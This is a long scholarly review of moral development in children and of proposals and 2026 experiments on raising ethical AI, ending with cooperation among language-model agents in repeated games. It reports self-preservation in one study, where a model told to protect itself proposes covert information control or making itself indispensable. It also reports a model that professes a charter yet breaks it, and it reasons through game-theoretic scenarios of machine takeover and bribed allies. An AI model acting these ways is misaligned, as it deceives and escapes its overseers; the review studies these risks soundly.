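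Suppose adults scold a child four times for leaving a toy on the floor. The rule might be narrow ("don't leave your toys there") or wide ("don't let any toy lie there", even if someone else dropped it). Say the narrow rule covers five kinds of situation and the wide rule covers those five plus five more. If the examples are drawn at random from the situations that the rule covers, each example has a probability of 1/5 under the narrow rule and 1/10 under the wide rule. Four examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 2⁴, or 16 to 1. A child who began with no preference should now be about 94% confident in the narrow rule.

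Nichols and colleagues found that adults who learned invented rules from examples drew similar conclusions. This may help explain why people often judge causing harm more severely than allowing it. The account is newer than the others and has been tested less with young children. It explains how a child learns what a rule requires, which is different from caring about the rule.

### What infants do

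If children cared about others before anyone taught them to, that would suggest some of the motivation is innate. In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested 24 children aged 18 months. An adult stranger had trouble with ten tasks, such as reaching a dropped marker or opening a cabinet with his hands full. He did not ask for help, praise the children or reward them. Twenty-two of the children helped at least once, most within seconds. They seldom picked up a marker that the adult had thrown down on purpose, so they were responding to his goal and not just playing with the marker.

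In a 2008 experiment, the same researchers gave some 20-month-olds toys for helping. These children later helped less than those who had received nothing, which suggests that the toys had not been their original motive. This result poses a problem for attempts to train kindness with rewards alone.

Toddlers who help without a reward in a laboratory may still have been taught to help. Audun Dahl observed families at home and found that parents often encouraged infants to help and thanked them for it. Railton relies on the toddler evidence, but his argument is compatible with Dahl's finding because he is interested in how children learn from social life.

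A more famous experiment seemed to show that moral evaluation begins much earlier. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the infants could reach for either character, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. Later studies gave mixed results, and a 2018 meta-analysis estimated that about two thirds of infants preferred helpful characters.

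The ManyBabies 4 project then repeated the hill experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported that the laboratories tested 1,018 infants and could use the results of 567, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. Of these infants, 49.3% chose the helper. In a comparison condition where the characters pushed an object that had no eyes, 55.9% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

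A sample this large would very likely have revealed a preference as strong as the one in the original study. The infants watched videos instead of a live show, which might have weakened a real effect, and the result does not rule out a preference that appears later or in other situations. But the hill experiment can no longer support the claim that babies are born with a moral sense. The toddlers' helping is better evidence of early concern for others, though by 18 months a child has had a lot of social experience.

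### From the child machine to virtuous agents

In 1950, Turing proposed building a machine with a mind like a child's and educating it. He divided the development of an adult mind into its initial state, its education and its other experience. Drechsler and Plump (2026) point out in *Formal Raising* that he did not expect to teach the machine through rewards and punishments alone. He also wanted it to accept instructions in a symbolic language, and considered building in a system of logical inference. Turing said he had taught a simple child machine a few things, but that his method was too unorthodox to count as a success. He was aiming for intelligence and did not propose a moral curriculum.

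In 2008, Ben Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj proposed a sequence of moral stages for machines in *Stages of Ethical Development in Artificial General Intelligence Systems*. They combined Piaget's and Kohlberg's stages with the work of Carol Gilligan, who had criticised Kohlberg for undervaluing care. Their system would progress from a pre-ethical stage to conventional and then mature ethics as its reasoning improved. They thought progress would depend on combining uncertain inference with simulation, so that the system could imagine a situation from another person's position. The proposal was theoretical, and no experiment showed that a machine would pass through the stages or that better reasoning would make it behave better.

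In *Building machines that learn and think about morality*, Burr and Keeling focus more on two kinds of learning than on stages. A model-free learner, like the Q-learning agents described earlier, learns which actions lead to reward without representing why. A model-based learner represents how its actions change the world and uses that to plan. Burr and Keeling suggest that human morality uses both, with quick habits for familiar situations and deliberation for others. Habits can respond to the wrong things, as when people help someone suffering nearby but ignore someone far away. An agent that can switch to deliberation might correct this. They do not train such an agent, and deliberation would correct the bias only if the agent already gave the distant person's suffering some weight.

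Aristotle thought that people become generous by practising generosity. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) argues for building moral machines from the bottom up, and one of the papers in this thesis applies Aristotle's idea to simulated agents that share a limited resource. Each agent has adjustable dispositions that stand for virtues such as generosity. It acts on them, observes the outcome, and strengthens or weakens them according to a measure of flourishing. The agents learned to handle the cooperation problems they faced. But the designer had to define flourishing, just as the designers in earlier experiments had to define the intrinsic reward. An agent rewarded for its own success could acquire very different habits by the same process.

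In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) wants future agents to learn values in stages that match their growing abilities. A child first learns to control tantrums and only later to handle complicated responsibilities, and people house-train a puppy before giving it much freedom. An agent would similarly learn simple restraint while it could do only a few things, then more demanding values as it became able to do more. Minai hopes the early values would become so deeply embedded that the agent would find violating them intolerable. He has not tested this, and he accepts that even well-raised agents could fail under stress or bad influence, as people do. His goal is behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone affected.

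### Model raising

A language model usually acquires most of its abilities during pretraining, the long phase of text prediction before it is trained as an assistant. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue that values added only after pretraining are superficial. They propose rewriting the pretraining text so that the model learns values and knowledge together.

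All the text would come from the perspective of a single "I". The model would see someone sit down to read *Moby Dick*, instead of seeing the book's opening on its own. It might learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about caring for the land. The texts would progress from simple definitions of honesty to historical cases of corruption and finally to dilemmas in medicine or law. An existing language model would do the rewriting, because no group of people could rewrite so much text.

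Aydin and colleagues present this as an idea to consider and report no experiment. The comparison with childhood is weakest where they describe social interaction. A child who snatches a toy sees another child cry, and what happens next depends on what the first child did. In model raising, the "I" in the text apologises because someone wrote the apology in advance. The model learns to predict it, but nothing the model does affects the other child. Aydin and colleagues say that values such as empathy and trust come from taking part in interactions instead of watching them. They also acknowledge that the conversations would be scripts, so by their own standard the model would not be taking part.

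Drechsler and Plump accept the idea of raising a model but want some of its values open to inspection. In their Formal Raising, each possible action comes with a list of the ethical properties it violates, and a small program compares the actions one priority level at a time. Suppose an attacker asks where someone is hiding. Telling the truth endangers a life (priority 100), while lying violates truthfulness (priority 50). The program chooses the lie because the two actions first differ at level 100, so nobody has to write an exception that permits lying to save a life.

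The results of such comparisons could serve as training examples for a model, and its teachers could use ties to find gaps in the curriculum. So far, Drechsler and Plump have worked through examples with the program but have not trained a model.

The program records only whether an action violates each property, so endangering one person counts the same as endangering a thousand, and a small risk to life that crosses the threshold outweighs any loss of privacy. More importantly, someone or something else has to decide what counts as manipulation or danger before the program starts. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge this limit. It brings back the difficulty of applying principles to cases, which was one of the main reasons for turning from rules to learning.

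### Does early training matter?

Several experiments published in 2026 tested parts of these proposals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, including Aydin, 2026) came closest to testing model raising. The researchers wrote a constitution, a list of principles for the assistant, and had a language model add short first-person reflections based on it to about 10% of the pretraining documents. They then trained models with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The reflections appeared throughout pretraining for some models and only in its last stage for others. All the models then received the same training as assistants.

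The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training. In one, an AI discovers that a trial of a life-saving drug used fabricated results, and must choose between reporting this and keeping the drug available. Models that had seen the reflections from the start chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than those that saw them late. They also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among their values, while the other models favoured learning and creativity. In smaller models trained on less text, the difference on the dilemmas was only about 4 points.

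Models that saw the reflections late resisted attempts to trick them into giving harmful answers at least as well as models that saw them early. The early models did better on the dilemmas, but this advantage depended on later training in the same style as the reflections and mostly did not appear with ordinary assistant training.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used text that described AIs from the outside, such as stories and news articles. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any training as an assistant. The researchers had generated thousands of documents about situations similar to those in the first set of questions, but none for the second set.

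| Pretraining text | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary web text** | 45% | 40% |
| **Web text with most discussion of AI removed** | 31% | 22% |
| **Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AIs** | 51% | 40% |
| **Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AIs** | 9% | 6% |

The last model also improved on the second set, so it had not just memorised answers to particular questions. Much of the difference remained after training as an assistant. But the documents did not have to come early. After assistant training, models that had seen them throughout pretraining chose the bad action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that had seen about a tenth as many, all in a short extra phase at the end.

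This seems to conflict with Minder and colleagues' result. One possible explanation is that Tice and colleagues' documents showed AIs facing choices much like those in the test, so a model could learn what to do from brief exposure. Minder and colleagues' models had to extend general principles to unfamiliar dilemmas, which may take longer to learn. Neither group had the resources to repeat its largest training runs with different random starting points, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

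In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when safety interventions began. They trained models only on safe text until 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, then added harmful material rewritten to explain why it was harmful, along with examples of refusing dangerous requests. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% often produced the safest models, even though these had trained on less of the added material than models that started at 0%. Starting at 0% was best when the researchers used a generation method that steers the model away from text it associates with a warning label.

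Timing therefore affects what a model learns, but the best time depends on the material and the test. None of these experiments supports a general rule that values must be taught first. They also leave much of model raising untested. For example, Minder and colleagues did not order their documents from simple to difficult, and they trained their model on reflections about other people's texts rather than on experiences resembling a childhood.

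### Moral talk and moral conduct

Kohlberg's stages classify what people say, which makes them easy to apply to language models. Tanmay and colleagues used the Defining Issues Test, in which a respondent reads a dilemma and ranks the four most important of twelve considerations. A consideration from Stage 5 or 6 earns 40 points if ranked first, 30 if second, 20 if third and 10 if fourth, so someone who ranks such considerations first and third scores 60.

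In 2023, GPT-4 scored about as high as a typical graduate student on a test of moral development. By the usual interpretation of the test, many adults never reach that level. But on two of the nine dilemmas, no model did better than random ranking. The test also supplies the principled considerations, so a model trained on a lot of moral philosophy can pick them out without having to act on them.

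Endo (2025), in *Developmental Support Approach to AI's Autonomous Growth*, tried to move GPT-4o up Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Endo had the model answer a moral dilemma, gave it an explanation of the stages, and asked it to judge which stage its answer showed. The model then wrote the answer it might have given at a higher stage. Endo trained the model on these new answers and taught it to prefer them to the originals. A separate language model rated the trained model's answers to new dilemmas at Stage 6, and developmental psychologists checked the ratings.

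The training taught the model to produce the kind of answer that scores well on the test, so a high score shows that the model learned that style. It is also strange to treat Stage 6 as an achievement for a machine when Kohlberg's own group had stopped scoring it in people.

Endo also told the models to protect their own existence by any means and asked how to remove human interference. The original model suggested covertly controlling information. The trained model wrote about coexistence and cooperation, but added that it would "ensure that my existence is perceived as natural and indispensable". This answer sounds more moral than the original model's but keeps part of the same goal, because an AI that made itself indispensable would be very hard to switch off.

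The experiments on early training use better measures, but most still don't measure conduct. Minder and colleagues calculated how probable their models found each answer, because models this small often hedged or refused when they wrote freely. Tice and colleagues asked models to choose between two described actions. Both methods show which action the model associates with an AI assistant, but neither tests what the model does. Sam and colleagues' test is closer to conduct, since refusing to write dangerous instructions is an action for a chatbot. However, it covers only one kind of action, and a model can learn to refuse without learning to detect anyone's needs.

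Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured both what models said and what the same models chose. They invented a world in which a dispatcher hires crews for trading voyages, and trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the crew that the charter required was also the cheapest. In new cases where the required crew was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

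The researchers then repeated the practice stage but changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the dispatcher hired the cheapest crew in violation of the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, however, its answers about the charter were as accurate as the first model's, and they were about as likely to express a preference for following the rules over making a profit. It also broke the charter more often as the crew required by the charter became more expensive, while the first model's choices hardly changed with the price.

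In a related experiment, a model could reason in writing before choosing, and learned by reinforcement on cases where both motives led to the same choice. It sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then picked the profitable crew. Blasi's review of research on people describes a similar gap between principle and practice, but the gap is far more extreme here. An interviewer could not have told these models apart just by asking about their values.

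The same experiments show that early reading can influence choices when later examples do not make the motive clear. The charter had seven rules, and in one version the practice examples covered only five. Reading about the charter raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53% in the larger of the two models and from 26% to 37% in the smaller one. Even so, a hospital could not rely on a robot that followed an unpractised rule about half the time.

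### The detached lever

In 2008 Yudkowsky published an objection to the idea of raising a machine. He called the mistake the detached lever fallacy, after a science fiction story in which a captain finds the lever that makes an alien ship pass through asteroids. The captain removes the lever and installs it in his own ship, which can then do the same. In reality the lever would do nothing, because the machinery it controlled would still be in the alien ship.

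Yudkowsky thinks loving parents are like the lever, the simple, visible part of a process that depends mostly on complicated, hidden machinery. Children respond to kindness by growing kinder because their brains evolved to react this way. An AI without that machinery might respond to a loving upbringing quite differently, or not at all.

In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a chimpanzee named Gua alongside their baby son Donald, treating the two alike. Gua learned to use a spoon and respond to many spoken phrases, but she never learned to speak. Donald started to copy her food calls. The same home had very different effects on two closely related species, and a computer program has much less in common with a child than a chimpanzee does.

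One reply to this objection is that designers can build the missing machinery into agents. Minai wants agents to have innate traits that make them easier to align, and Burr and Keeling discuss the evolved "start-up software" that helps people learn. Yoshida and Man's agents shared food reliably only once a partner's hunger counted as their own, which shows that a built-in motive can make sharing reliable. But sharing food needs only one simple motive, and nobody has a list of the motives children are born with.

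Supporters of statistical learning might answer that children need less special machinery than Yudkowsky supposes. If children work out moral rules with the same abilities they use to learn words, a machine with those abilities could work them out too. The ManyBabies result somewhat supports this reply by removing one piece of evidence for innate moral preferences. But the reply answers only half of the objection, because a machine that used general learning to find out which acts people condemn would still need some reason to avoid them.

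Language models provide a stronger reply, which was not available in 2008. They learn from text by people who do have the evolved machinery, and that text records how people respond to kindness, cruelty and need. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, adding stories about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of the training text, greatly changed the models' choices, although nobody had built in a moral instinct.

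An upbringing may still change something very different in a machine from what it changes in a child. A toddler who helps a stranger pick up a marker shows some concern for what the stranger wants. A language model trained on a million stories about helpful AIs has learned what such an AI would probably do next. Baines and colleagues needed only 164 examples to change what their model did, while its professed values stayed almost intact. Yudkowsky was right that nobody can predict an upbringing's effect on a machine from its effect on children, but he was wrong if he meant that it could have no useful effect without evolved machinery.

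## The argument that social learning leads to ethical sensitivity

Yudkowsky's objection raises the question of what a machine would need in place of a child's evolved machinery. Railton thinks the requirements could be fairly modest: curiosity, a readiness to trust, and a large capacity to learn. An agent with these traits that grew up among others would pick up ethical sensitivity much as a child picks up grammar. He offers this as speculation, but he has an argument for it.

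1. Open-ended intelligence, the ability to solve new problems of many kinds, depends on learning from and with others.
2. Learning from and with others requires default trust and default cooperation.
3. To predict other agents well, a learner has to represent their goals and interests from a standpoint other than its own.
4. Ethical judgment uses these same capacities.
5. Nothing in premises 1 to 4 is special to humans.

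He concludes that artificial agents that grow up socially could become sensitive to ethical considerations, and that this sensitivity would be hard to remove. If a company adds moral rules to a finished machine, a thief can delete them without making it any less clever. But removing ethical sensitivity would make the machine much less useful if that sensitivity is part of what makes it intelligent.

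### Learning from others and learning with them

A two-year-old child working alone solves problems about as well as a chimpanzee of the same age. But two-year-olds can also join someone in a task, take a role in it and share the proceeds without any further reward, which even adult chimpanzees do not do. Railton thinks this ability explains much of the gap that later opens between humans and chimpanzees, because language and culture let each generation start from what earlier ones learned. He expects something similar of machines, for example that self-driving cars that pooled their data would learn to handle unusual situations better than cars that each kept their data to gain an advantage.

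Some machines have become very capable without learning from others. In his 2022 Uehiro lectures at Oxford, Railton himself describes AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. He points out that chess is a small world with a clear test of success, and that learning to navigate social life would take far more experience.

Language models are a more difficult case because they learn about almost everything from text by millions of people, without cooperating with any of them. The writers did cooperate, since a language survives only if enough speakers use it sincerely and helpfully. Premise 1 is therefore plausible for the community that produces the knowledge, but a learner that arrives later can use that knowledge without contributing anything. Railton recognises that people with "Machiavellian" personalities do this by exploiting others' trust, but he replies that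 exploiting a community of inquirers is different from building one. However, an AI company does not need its model to build a community, because one already exists.

### Default trust

Default trust means relying on others at first, without proof, and adjusting that trust with experience. Railton begins with an infant's trust in her own senses. She cannot check whether they are reliable without using them, so she has to rely on them to learn anything, including where they mislead her. The same is true of other people, because an infant who waited for proof that adults were reliable would never have the interactions that could provide it.

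Trusting new partners by default works better when agents meet repeatedly and enough partners are reliable. Suppose an agent gains 1 each time it relies on a reliable partner and loses 2 each time it relies on an unreliable one, and that half of all partners are reliable. If it meets each partner only once, trusting loses 0.5 per partner on average. If it can deal with each partner ten times and drops unreliable ones after the first loss, it gains 10 from each reliable partner and loses 2 to each unreliable one, an average gain of 4 per partner. An agent that never trusts anyone gets 0. But if only one partner in ten were reliable, default trust would lose an average of 0.8 per partner even with repeated meetings, so never trusting would be better.

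People seem to start out trusting. Railton notes that adults often cooperate in the first round of a prisoner's dilemma, and that researchers who ran bargaining games in small-scale societies found almost nobody as selfish as standard economic theory predicts. But agents also have to become less trusting when others abuse their trust. Drivers in California learned that Waymo's early self-driving cars would stop and wait if someone jumped in ahead of them at an intersection, so the cars had to become more assertive.

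The second premise combines trust and cooperation, but pretraining a language model involves only a kind of default reliance, in which the model is adjusted to predict whatever text it receives. The model does not have to cooperate, because no writer will stop dealing with it if it proves untrustworthy. Training in which other agents respond to what the learner does, as in Softmax's simulated worlds, fits the premise much better.

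### Understanding what others want

Foraging animals track where things are in relation to themselves and where those things are in relation to each other. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, describes brain recordings from rats that had explored a maze. While the rats rested, their brains replayed routes through it and constructed shortcuts they had never taken. He thinks infants map their social world in a similar way. They notice how competent and helpful adults are with third parties, and use this to decide whom to learn from. An agent that saw people only as sources of benefit to itself would often predict their behavior wrongly.

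However, an agent can understand people's interests without caring about them, which is also the objection to Softmax's training. For example, a fraudster who understands lonely pensioners better than their families do fully satisfies premise 3.

Railton's own standard rules out the fraudster, because it requires giving weight to others' goals. In the lectures, Railton says that such a machine would start with "motivational priors", including default cooperativeness, a willingness to contribute to a group without exact repayment, and some concern for how unrelated others fare. He told the philosopher Katrien Devolder in an interview that concern could simply mean giving some weight to another agent's utility function, the ranking of outcomes that guides its choices, and need not involve warm feelings. Automated fishing boats that valued only their own catch would overfish, as people do, but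 boats that also valued the others' success could learn to fish sustainably.

How much weight an agent must give to others' interests in order to cooperate depends on the case. Suppose an extra trip brings one fishing crew 10 more fish but eventually leaves each of four other crews with 4 fewer. The first crew will stay in port only if it values a fish lost by another crew at more than 0.625 of one of its own.

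This answer repairs the argument but also limits it, because whoever writes the boat's utility function sets the weight. As with the intrinsic rewards described earlier, a designer has to make others' needs matter to the agent, even if the agent learns what those needs are through social learning.

A similar gap appears in Railton's account of the moral point of view. He says that moral inquiry, like science, aims to be impartial, general, consistent and independent of special authority, and to guide thought and action. Morality is also concerned with harm and benefit for their own sake, which science does not need to be. Learning to predict people accurately could well make an agent more impartial and consistent, as it does a good psychologist, but it would not by itself make the agent care when someone is hurt.

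### The trolley polls

Premise 4 is that people have no special faculty for ethical judgment. Part of the evidence comes from brain imaging, which shows that moral judgments engage a network of regions people also use to remember, imagine the future and work out what others are thinking. Railton warns that it is too early for a definitive picture of how the brain makes moral judgments.

His more original evidence comes from his lectures at the University of Michigan, where students used keypads to confidentially answer questions about cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers.

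- **Switch:** Pulling a lever diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one worker.
- **Loop:** The side track leads back to the main one, so the five survive only because the trolley hits a large worker on the side track and stops.
- **Footbridge:** Pushing a large man off a bridge stops the trolley and kills him.
- **Beckon:** A large man across the track cannot see the trolley. If someone beckons to him, he steps onto the track and dies, and his body stops it.
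- **Wave:** Waving to one side makes the five step off the track, but another worker standing beside it follows the same signal, steps onto the track and dies.

Students said whether one should act, and how learning that their roommate had done so would affect their trust in the roommate.

| Case | Said one should act | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Switch** | About 80% | Mostly none |
| **Loop** | About 80% | Mostly none |
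| **Wave** | 70–90% | Mostly none |
| **Footbridge** | 25–30% | 70–80% would trust the roommate less |
| **Beckon** | 30–40% | Almost the same as Footbridge |

Some psychologists explain the usual answer to Footbridge as a gut reaction against killing someone with one's own muscles. Beckon counts against this, because most students disapprove of it even though the killing takes only a gesture from a distance. Most approve of Wave, where a gesture also lures someone to his death. Railton suggests that the students are asking what kind of person would do such a thing, using models of character built from ordinary social experience. When he asked how they would feel on meeting the victim's family, they mostly expected guilt after Switch, Loop and Wave, but shame after Footbridge and Beckon. He takes the shame as a sign that they thought others would see a defect in their character.

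He also asked students whether a self-driving car should be programmed to hit a wall and kill its occupant if this would spare five pedestrians. Over several years, approval rose from 35% to 65%, while answers to the trolley problems stayed much the same. Railton thinks students came to treat the car case as a question about general rules, not about anyone's character.

Railton calls the polls "suggestive only", since they were not controlled experiments. They also don't show which judgment comes first. About 75% of students said one should not push the man, and 70–80% would trust the pusher less, but they might distrust the pusher because they already think pushing is wrong. An older principle, that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect, also explains the answers to every case except Loop. Railton notes that the order in which people hear the cases may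 affect their answers to Loop.

If he is right about the students, his explanation supports premise 4. It would also mean that a manipulative roommate could use the same model of character to work out which acts to hide.

### Can a machine learn as people do?

To support premise 5, Railton points to machine vision. Researchers trained neural networks on large numbers of images without specifying which features to look for. The first layers learned to detect edges and later layers more complex shapes, much as the human visual system does. A general learning method can therefore reach a solution similar to ours.

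The comparison works better for knowledge than for motives. Detecting edges helps any learner make sense of images, but being kind does not benefit every capable learner in social life, as successful fraudsters show.

Railton also compares artificial agents to governments and companies, which lack feelings and a unified consciousness but can still make plans, sign contracts and keep commitments. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, points out that companies respond to moral reasons because they are made up of people, whereas artificial systems have no human members. If a factory owner decides to dump poison in a river, an employee may refuse to open the valve, but in a fully automated factory someone would have to build a machine that could refuse.

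### Would losing ethics make a machine less intelligent?

Railton relies partly on research about psychopathy to support the claim that ethical sensitivity would be hard to remove. He cites studies linking psychopathy to lower general mental ability, poor attention and impulse control, and difficulty foreseeing bad outcomes, including for the psychopaths themselves. These problems make it hard for them to maintain long-term plans or relationships. These findings count against the popular image of the psychopath as a perfectly rational person without a conscience.

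But traits can fail together without depending on each other. A stroke can take away both speech and the use of an arm, though speaking doesn't require the arm. People with Machiavellian personalities are also a counterexample, since Railton accepts that they can be quite intelligent and successful. He replies that no known human community is mainly disposed to follow their selfish strategy, and that the most effective communities depart furthest from it. This is a reason to want a trustworthy community, but it doesn't show that a ruthless individual within one must be less intelligent.

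Current language models offer the claim little support. After a small change in its training, Baines and colleagues' model could still describe its charter but largely stopped following it. That model had not learned socially in Railton's sense, however, so the experiment does not directly test the claim.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so his thesis allows for a highly intelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If he is right, no amount of intelligence guarantees ethical sensitivity.

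Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, while Railton's argument is mainly about what a social upbringing would tend to produce, so both could be right. The difficulty for Railton is that the paperclip machine could have the same upbringing. It would have good reasons to trust people, cooperate with them, learn what they want and keep its promises, because all of this would help it get metal. Its behaviour might therefore look ethical, but only while it needed people's help.

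### When people have little to offer

Railton suggests that humans are more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder", and that a superintelligent machine should be able to see this. Whether he is right depends on how much people can contribute.

Suppose a group of people own some land and power stations, and a powerful machine has three options each year.

- It can treat them as partners. Together they produce 12 and divide it.
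- It can treat them as peons. Forced workers produce less and need guarding, which leaves the machine with 5.
- It can treat them as fodder, taking the land and power stations and running them alone. This earns it 4.

Railton is right in this case. Partnership is better for the machine as long as its share is more than 5, so people can keep almost 7.

Now suppose the machine improves until it can produce 11 alone with the same land and power stations, while a partnership still produces 12. People still contribute something, and cooperation is still the most productive arrangement. But the machine now has no selfish reason to accept less than 11, which leaves people with 1 at most. If people need 2 to stay alive, they could not survive on any bargain that a selfish machine would accept.

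Repeating the game does not help. Tit-for-tat works because a defector loses the gains from later cooperation, but here the machine does better every year by taking over, so a longer future only adds to its gains. A more intelligent machine would be more likely to notice this.

Some of Railton's own evidence supports this. In the bargaining games, people expected more sharing in societies whose members depended heavily on one another than in more self-sufficient ones. They still expected some sharing everywhere, but a machine that needed nobody would be far more self-sufficient than any human community.

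In the lectures, Railton approaches the problem through Thomas Hobbes, whose "laws of nature" require people to seek peace where they can, return favours and pardon those who repent. Railton thinks the laws would suit artificial agents too, but accepts that they apply only among agents of roughly equal power. He doubts that a very intelligent machine would want to dominate others when it could accomplish more by being reasonable. That is a good reply if the machine could accomplish more that way, but the improved machine in the example could not.

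His more practical answer comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who held that a common enemy gives very different parties a common interest. Less powerful AIs would not want one machine to dominate them either, so they could help people resist it. He told Devolder that they might also be better than people at anticipating its actions. He compares this to protection against dictators, which he thinks depends on an alert population that can mobilise.

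In the example, suppose such an alliance could reduce the machine's payoff from a takeover by 6 a year, to only 5. People could then keep almost 7 again. This is Railton's best answer because it works even if the dominant machine cares about nobody.

This works only if the allies stay loyal. The machine would gain by paying them up to 6 a year to stand aside. People need 2 to live on, so they could offer at most 5. Allies that cared only about payment would therefore take the machine's offer, unless they feared it would turn on them next. Machines can also conspire with one another. Railton imagines cars of one make misleading other drivers in a crowded car park to get the best spaces.

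Railton also has an argument meant to appeal even to someone with no special loyalty to humans. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 3 is right about 65% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. Railton concludes that a diverse community of humans and AIs would make better decisions about the world than a single superintelligence.

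This is a reason to consult many minds, but a dominant machine could consult them without sharing power. The calculation also assumes that the voters make independent errors, which copies of one AI model would not. A single machine that was right 99% of the time would still do slightly better than the 101 voters.

If bargaining and alliances both fail, people would have to rely on the machine's concern for them. In the example, a machine that valued each unit people received more than half as much as one of its own would leave them the 2 they need. Hume argued similarly in 1751 that if we lived among creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment, the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. Relying on the machine's concern brings the argument back to the weak point in premise 3, because learning about people's needs does not make a machine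 care about them.

### The case for machines that can refuse

In an interview with Perry (2020), *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems*, Railton argued against trying to avoid the problem by building machines that always obey, because machines with no moral independence would willingly serve anyone with bad intentions. Since some people will have such machines, he thinks the best defence is to ally with AIs that themselves respond to ethical considerations.

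Railton's example is a machine caring for an elderly person whose vital signs show a problem, but who asks it not to tell the doctor. Railton wants the machine to consider whether this preference is in the person's interest, though he accepts that it could judge wrongly. Many people would say that a competent adult is entitled to keep a symptom private, so the machine might do wrong by acting independently. A family can replace a care machine that oversteps, but they could not replace the powerful machine in the bargaining example, and Railton told Devolder that nobody can programme a guarantee against a dominant AI.

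### Evolved or taught?

Gudmunsen also wants machines with moral independence, but doubts that people can usually design them. For Gudmunsen, a moral agent has to respond adequately to moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, but it does not have to be conscious. Gudmunsen imagines a Moral Decision Machine that applies a database of human moral decisions to new situations. The machine responds to moral reasons as well as people do, but it is not responsible for its choices because it always defers to the people in its database.

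Designed agents in general have a similar problem. Gudmunsen holds that an agent is autonomous only if no other agent is the main causal source of its actions. If a designer chose a machine's purpose, and would have built it differently for a different purpose, the designer is usually that source. Gudmunsen thinks this applies to every existing artificial system. Evolution is not an agent, so a machine that evolved could be autonomous.

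Gudmunsen proposes evolving three kinds of capacities. Bees have biological dispositions to help, such as stinging an intruder even though the sting kills the bee. Chimpanzees also have psychological capacities, including emotional reactions to what others intend. Humans also have moral concepts, which let them respond to a much wider range of reasons, and more precisely. Gudmunsen expects simple dispositions to evolve fairly easily in artificial life, meaning simulated organisms that reproduce and change. Moral concepts would be much harder to evolve, since probably only one species on Earth has them. Designers might have to supply some of the conceptual capacities directly, which could undermine the machine's autonomy.

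Railton and Gudmunsen use "autonomy" differently. For Railton, a child shows autonomy by refusing a harmful order, regardless of the child's history. A machine he had raised with built-in trust and carefully chosen companions could pass his test but fail Gudmunsen's. This need not worry Railton, who says in the lectures that an artificial ally does not have to be a full moral agent. His test is more useful for anyone mainly concerned with how machines will treat people, because a patient in danger needs a robot that will refuse to give the wrong dose, whatever the source of its refusal.

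Gudmunsen values artificial moral agents largely because their non-human viewpoint could expose errors that all humans share, and to do this they need values of their own. But values that nobody chose may be bad. Spronck and Berendsen's simulated societies, for example, were stable even though theft was common. A designer could steer evolution toward kinder agents by changing the environment or removing the thieves. The more the designer steers, however, the more the agents' behaviour results from the designer's choices, and the weaker the case that they are autonomous in Gudmunsen's sense.

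## Cooperation among language models in repeated games

Waibel and colleagues' robots started with random genes, and agents that learn from rewards start by acting more or less at random, so any cooperation among them has to come from selection or training. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on text about tit-for-tat, broken promises and shared harvests before it plays its first round, and its developers have also trained it to be a helpful assistant. Selection among language models therefore starts from a population that is already partly cooperative. This helps because cooperation often fails when too few cooperators are present at the start. In the earlier calculation, tit-for-tat could spread among defectors only once about 6% of the population played it.

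Strategies also spread differently among language models, by cultural rather than genetic evolution. A successful agent's strategy can be a few sentences of text, which another agent reads and revises.

### Passing strategies to the next generation

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studies this process in a donor game. Twelve agents each start with 10 units and play 12 rounds. In each round the agents form pairs, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives twice that amount. Agents alternate between giving and receiving and never meet the same partner twice, so only reputation can make giving worthwhile. A donor sees what the recipient last gave, what the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

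If nobody gives anything, everyone ends with 10 units. If everyone always gives everything, they end with an average of 30,720 units, because the group's wealth doubles in every round after the first.

After the last round, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, write their own strategies, and join the next generation. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times with each of three models that are now old. Average wealth rose over the generations among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, changed little among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, and fell among GPT-4o agents. One GPT-4o strategy from the first generation opened by giving 20%, and one from the tenth opened by giving 6%. In a similar comparison for Claude, the opening gift rose from 40% to 62%, and the later strategy gave less to anyone who had recently given under 24%.

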